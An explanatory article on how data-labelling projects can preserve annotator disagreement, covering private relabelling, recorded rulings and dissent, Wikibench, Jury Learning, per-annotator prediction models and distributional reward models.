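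## How can a labelling process keep dissent on record?

Annotators can discuss disputed items without erasing their disagreement if the project saves what each of them thought before and after the discussion. The six steps below draw on separate experiments, some of which didn't involve data labelling, and nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

1. Annotators answer alone, rate their confidence and write a one-line reason. In Deutsch and Gerard's line experiment, students who had written down an answer rarely gave in to a false majority. People may cling to a wrong label in the same way, so the instructions should tell them that changing an answer is fine.
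2. A coordinator works out why the answers differ. A misreading, a missing fact, an unclear rule and a difference in values each need a different remedy.
3. The panel discusses only what discussion can settle. Members can correct misreadings and share facts. If the rule is unclear, they write a question for whoever owns the policy, since another panel might read the rule the opposite way. If their values differ, they can explain themselves, but nobody asks them to agree.
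4. Everyone answers again in private. In the Buenos Aires experiment, averages of people's private answers after discussion were more accurate overall than averages of the answers their groups had agreed on. People also change labels just because they look again, so annotators should relabel a random tenth of the disputed items without discussing them, for comparison.
5. The second form includes "unresolved", much like the "irresolvable" option in the 2018 panel experiment. It means that the annotator thinks the panel can't settle the item under the current rules, which is different from being personally unsure. The project shouldn't pay a bonus for agreement, which would discourage people from choosing it.
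6. The project stores both sets of answers with the reasons, and keeps any final ruling in a separate field, as *AURA-Eval* did.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that when judges can't agree, courts issue one binding ruling by majority vote and formally record the dissenting opinions. They also call for developers to release each annotator's preference labels. The HelpSteer2 team first published only average scores, but could add the individual scores later because it had kept them.

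### One item from start to finish

Suppose the three annotators from the earlier example use this process to label the chatbot's list of cleaning products that are dangerous to mix. On the form, they record whether the answer is accurate and whether the policy allows it.

The third annotator objects that the chatbot named the wrong gas for one pair of products and that someone could use the list to make a gas on purpose. The first objection is about a fact, so the annotator shows the others a reference and they accept the correction. The second exposes a gap in the policy, which forbids instructions for making toxic substances but has no rule on whether naming a gas counts as giving them. The panel sends that question to the policy lead, and everyone relabels the item in private.

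| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate? First answer | Yes, sure | Yes, unsure | No, sure |
| Accurate? Second answer | No, sure | No, sure | No, sure |
| Allowed? First answer | Yes, sure | Yes, unsure | No, sure |
| Allowed? Second answer | Yes, sure | Unresolved | No, sure |
| Reason for second answer on policy | Reads like the warning on a bottle | Policy is silent on naming gases | Someone could use it to make the gas |

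The rest of the record describes the item as a whole:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause of disagreement | Accuracy: missing fact. Policy: unclear wording |
| What changed minds | Reference supplied by annotator 3 |
| Ruling | Inaccurate, but allowed |
| Decided by | Policy lead, under version 4 of the policy |
| Reason for ruling | The list names hazards but gives no quantities or method |
| Dissent from ruling | Annotator 3, on policy |

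A majority vote on the first answers would have recorded the list as accurate. A consensus label would probably have corrected that mistake but dropped the third annotator's objection to the policy. With the full record, a developer can train a safety filter on the ruling, and a researcher can still build a soft label from the first answers. If the company later forbids naming the gases, it can search the record for "unclear wording" to find other items that need new labels.

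The entry under "cause" is a judgment and may be wrong. Suppose the policy lead adds a sentence allowing such lists, and the third annotator still marks the next one harmful. The annotator may have missed the new sentence or may disagree with it, and a short written reason would usually show which.

### Inferring an annotator's policy from labels

Annotators' reasons take time to read and may be inaccurate. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* proposes inferring each annotator's rules from their labels alone. A language model first lists concepts that might matter for safety, such as ammunition, and software marks which of them appear in each text. For one dataset, the list had 483 concepts, and a typical text contained about ten. A simple model then learns which concepts, or combinations of them, lead a particular annotator to answer "unsafe". One version produces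 readable rules, so a coordinator can compare two annotators by listing the rules that only one of them seems to follow.

Most of the validation used language models as annotators. In one test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and, separately, to treat drugs as safe. The inferred policies correctly showed the difference.

The method was less reliable at reproducing ordinary labels. The abstract gives an accuracy above 80%, but accuracy for the five language models ranged from 71% to 83%. The readable rules also missed 22% to 53% of the texts that a model had marked unsafe in one dataset, and 38% to 52% in another.

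In another test, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove whatever violated the inferred policy. The annotating models' new labels matched the predictions for most of the edited texts, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

The researchers then applied the method to the human ratings in DICES. Among other patterns, they found that some raters marked a conversation unsafe when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled those replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them. The policy's owner can use a finding like this to decide what the policy should say about such replies.

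The method would have much less to learn from in a typical project, where someone might label 20 items, than it had in DICES, where every rater labelled 350 conversations. It also assumes that a concept can only make a text less safe, so it can't count a warning as making a text safer. The first two annotators allowed the cleaning-products list because it read like a warning, and the method could represent their view only indirectly, for example with a rule against "instructions" that the list doesn't break. As the researchers acknowledge, the inferred rules show what annotators disagree about but not why, so a coordinator still has to ask them.

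### Choosing who is on the panel

Recording dissent helps only if someone on the panel holds the dissenting view. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, and recommend defining the target population and setting recruitment quotas for its groups. Outsiders can rarely check whether developers do this, because developers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022, according to an analysis that Xu and colleagues cite.

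A project can also reserve seats for people an item affects, since many randomly chosen panels will include no one from a small group. Two reserved seats are better than one because an ally makes it easier to hold out against a majority, as in Asch's line experiment. A second seat also reduces the risk of mistaking one person's opinion for the group's. If 70% of a group finds a post offensive, one randomly chosen representative will not find it offensive 30% of the time, but with two, neither will find it offensive only 9% of the time. The two will disagree 42% of the time, which shows that the group is divided.

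When no affected person is available, a project might assign a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Even mistaken dissenters helped participants in the experiments by Asch and by Nemeth and Wachtler, but those participants thought the dissenters were sincere. An advocate who is known to be playing a part may have less influence. An advocate can also talk people out of a correct label, as happened with bad arguments in the early MicroTalk prototype. The advocate's assigned position shouldn't count as a label.

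Language models could also be used to add views missing from a discussion. Fulay and Roy tested this with 19 students at a three-day assembly on making their campus sustainable. Their tool transcribed each small group's discussion, suggested three people the decision might affect, and listed objections each might raise. The suggestions often included a local business owner, and some groups then decided to ask an expert panel how their proposals would affect small businesses.

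Students said the tool brought up views they had missed. They also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had spent the day in other discussions and the study had no comparison group. One student warned that the tool could "stifle diverse voices" by serving as a poor substitute for them. Fulay and Roy note that language models are less accurate at predicting minority opinions and can caricature the people they imitate. An annotation panel could use such a tool to suggest points to check, but shouldn't record its output as anyone's view.

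### Public labels on Wikipedia

*Wikibench* (2024) describes a system of the same name that keeps individual and shared labels side by side. Wikipedia volunteers use it to label edits as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith, so that the community can test the software that detects vandalism. Each volunteer gives an edit an individual label, which nobody else can change, and can mark it as low confidence. Each edit also has a shared "primary" label, which starts as the first volunteer's label. Anyone can change the primary label, and volunteers who disagree discuss it on a linked page. Wikibench never sets it by majority vote, because under Wikipedia's rules polling is no substitute for discussion.

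Twelve volunteers used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. The confidence ratings helped separate ambiguous edits from those on which volunteers held different views, much as Judgment Sieve's ranges did. Volunteers confidently gave opposite labels to one edit because it broke a style guideline but made the article easier to read.

Discussion also spread knowledge. One volunteer saw nothing wrong with a photograph of a Southeast Asian coffee product until a volunteer from Singapore explained that the company logo made it a copyright violation.

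Another dispute, over an edit that added too many links, led the volunteers to rewrite the definition of "damaging". They made "not damaging" the default for edits that leave an article neither better nor worse. This may have given volunteers arguing for "not damaging" an advantage in later discussions, as the reasonable doubt standard does for jurors who favour acquittal.

To check the primary labels, the researchers took 33 edits whose labels in Wikibench differed from those in an older system, where volunteers had labelled alone. Five other volunteers discussed these edits without seeing either label, and their conclusions matched Wikibench's labels more often than the older system's. This suggests that a second group would often reach the same consensus, but the sample was small and included only edits on which the two systems differed.

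The labels also reversed a comparison between two vandalism detectors. The newer detector's developers had found it more accurate at predicting which edits other users would undo, but the older one did better when judged against the primary labels. It had an 84% chance of ranking a randomly chosen damaging edit above a harmless one, compared with 79% for the newer detector. People undo edits for many reasons, and in some disputes the person undoing them is the vandal.

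Wikibench departs from the six steps by showing everyone's labels and usernames on an edit's page. One volunteer worried that "the small guys will follow" if respected editors answer first. A project could copy the system but hide other people's labels from each annotator until they have answered. It should also save each label's earlier versions, since volunteers can change their labels after a discussion.

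### Models that predict each annotator

If a dataset keeps each annotator's labels, developers can train a model to predict how each annotator would label a new item. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran did this by giving one language model a separate output layer for each annotator. All the layers use the same encoding of the text, but each learns only from its own annotator's labels. Developers can then take the majority of the predicted labels as the answer, or use the spread between them to flag items that people would probably dispute.

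On a hate-speech dataset with 18 annotators, this model predicted the majority label slightly better than one trained only on majority labels (F1-scores of 59.5 and 57.3), and took only about two minutes longer to train. The spread of its predictions also matched the annotators' actual disagreement more closely than standard measures of model uncertainty did.

On an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, the method did better for two emotions and worse for four. Some annotators had labelled too few examples of an emotion for their layers to learn anything. The researchers suggest using only the best-performing layers in such cases, but that could exclude the dissenters whose views the method was meant to keep.

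A separate layer for each person also becomes impractical with thousands of annotators. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) avoided this by adapting an approach from film recommendation software. Their model learns a numerical profile for each annotator and each demographic group, then combines these with the text to predict a rating. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4.

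Someone running a moderation system then chooses who should decide, for example a jury of six women and six men. The software draws 100 random juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The median of those averages is the verdict. The software also shows how many of the juries would have decided differently, and the smallest change in membership that would reverse the result. The jury's makeup can depend on the subject, so that a post about women's rights goes to a jury with more women.

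Predicted ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a conventional classifier. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only people's demographic groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the gain came from learning about individuals.

Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 moderators' choices. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of annotators and changed an average of 13.6% of decisions. But the comparison was with a different classifier, so some decisions may have changed because of the model rather than the choice of jurors. Jury Learning also predicts what people would answer alone, so it can't show whether they would have persuaded each other.

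Researchers now have many more ways to predict individual labels, but the newer methods are also less accurate for annotators who often disagree with others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. The algorithms included a version of Davani and colleagues' model and a recent general-purpose model for predicting missing entries in tables. A one-standard-deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement raised the squared error by 2.5% of its maximum, which is 0.4 for labels on a scale from 0 to 4. Leaving out any one family of algorithms made little difference to this result. The study didn't include Jury Learning, because the researchers avoided methods that use demographic information.

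Predictions were not significantly more accurate for annotators who had given more labels, so collecting more data from dissenters may not solve the problem. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset builders who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. That makes sense for a project that applies one rule, but in a project meant to record a range of views, it would improve the accuracy figures by removing the disagreement the model was supposed to learn. A dissenter's saved answer is therefore better evidence than a prediction of it.

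### Reward models with a range of scores

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one, so that it can distinguish an answer everyone finds mediocre from one that some people love and others hate. A common version predicts an average score r and a standard deviation s for each answer:

P(A over B) = Φ((r of A − r of B) / √(s of A² + s of B²))

Here Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose A averages 1, B averages 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1. The chance that someone prefers A is then 76%. It is still 76% if A's average and both standard deviations rise to 10. Comparisons alone therefore can't show how large the spread is, and a developer who reads the spread as a measure of disagreement may be misled.

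Fang and colleagues prove that two extra yes-or-no labels for each answer solve this problem. One records whether the answer is above a low standard of quality, and the other whether it is above a high one. For example, if the standards are −1 and 1, an answer that passes the low standard in 84% of ratings and the high one in 16% has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A second answer that passes them in 69% and 31% of ratings has the same average but a standard deviation of 2, so opinions about it are more divided.

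In tests on four preference datasets, this improved both the reward models and the chatbots trained with them. But the extra labels came from other reward models and LLM judges, so the ranges may partly reflect how those models score answers. An annotation project could instead collect these labels from people by asking them privately whether each answer is acceptable and whether it is good.

A bell curve has one peak, so it can't represent two opposed camps of annotators. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a model whose scores can form more than one peak, and finds that this happens more often when annotators disagree more strongly. But the model doesn't identify which annotators belong to each camp.

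Group-aware reward models are meant to keep disagreement between groups on record. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes one called PAL, based partly on methods political scientists use to place voters and politicians on the same map. It learns a shared map of preferences and a separate reward function for each person or subgroup. Developers could then see that one group prefers the full list of dangerous mixtures and another prefers a short warning. But they may need to know which group each annotator belongs to in order to find the single chatbot with the highest average reward across groups, and datasets often lack that information.

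These models preserve disagreement only if the next stage of training uses it. If a developer trains a chatbot on average scores alone, two answers that both average 0 receive the same reward, however divided people are about them. If the developer instead used the tenth-percentile score, an answer whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 would receive −1.3, and one with a standard deviation of 2 would receive −2.6. This favours answers that few people strongly dislike, but it can penalise a useful answer because a few people object to it.

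### Objections and costs

Money is the most obvious obstacle, and Xu and colleagues accept that keeping disagreement costs more. Suppose three annotators each label the same 1,000 items, spending 30 seconds on each, for a total of 25 hours. If they disagree on 300 items and each discussion takes 225 seconds of every annotator's time, as chats did in the Cicero experiment, discussing all 300 adds about 56 hours. Discussing only the 100 disagreements caused by a mistake, a question of fact or an unclear rule adds about 19 hours. Saving the first answers costs almost nothing, so a project that can't afford discussion can still keep those.

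Privacy is harder to protect because the records link a person to opinions about race, religion and sex, and sometimes to their own identity. Of the 11,262 annotators in Jury Learning's test data, only 54 were Hispanic, male and conservative. Adding age and education could narrow that to one person, even without a name. Projects can get consent for each use, publish broad categories and keep written reasons out of the public file. All these steps also limit what outsiders can check.

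Demographic data can also encourage stereotyping, since a developer might treat one predicted Black juror as representative of all Black people. Gordon and colleagues reduce this risk by modelling individuals and showing how much the members of each group differ. Whoever chooses the jury's makeup still decides which identities matter, and can choose badly or leave a group out on purpose.

Some saved answers will also be unstable, like the preferences that people changed after three days in the small study described earlier. Dated first and second answers record these changes, and the items that annotators relabel without discussion show how many labels would change anyway. If 20% of labels change after a second look without discussion and 25% change after a discussion, persuasion probably didn't cause most of the changes.

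Developers who use these methods must still decide how a system should act. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks them to state how a model should respond to disagreement and whose judgments define success. A chatbot might present several reasonable views, adopt the view a user asks for, or give each view in proportion to how many people hold it. For the last option, someone must choose the population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) combines models of different communities, such as Democrats and Republicans in the United States, and weights each model by its community's share of the population. This method assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

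A safety filter can only block or allow an answer, and Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use a simulated jury to avoid responsibility for such decisions. Naming the person who made each ruling makes responsibility harder to avoid. A project can also count how often rulings go against each annotator's second answer, and ask someone else to review the policy if they nearly always go against the same annotators.
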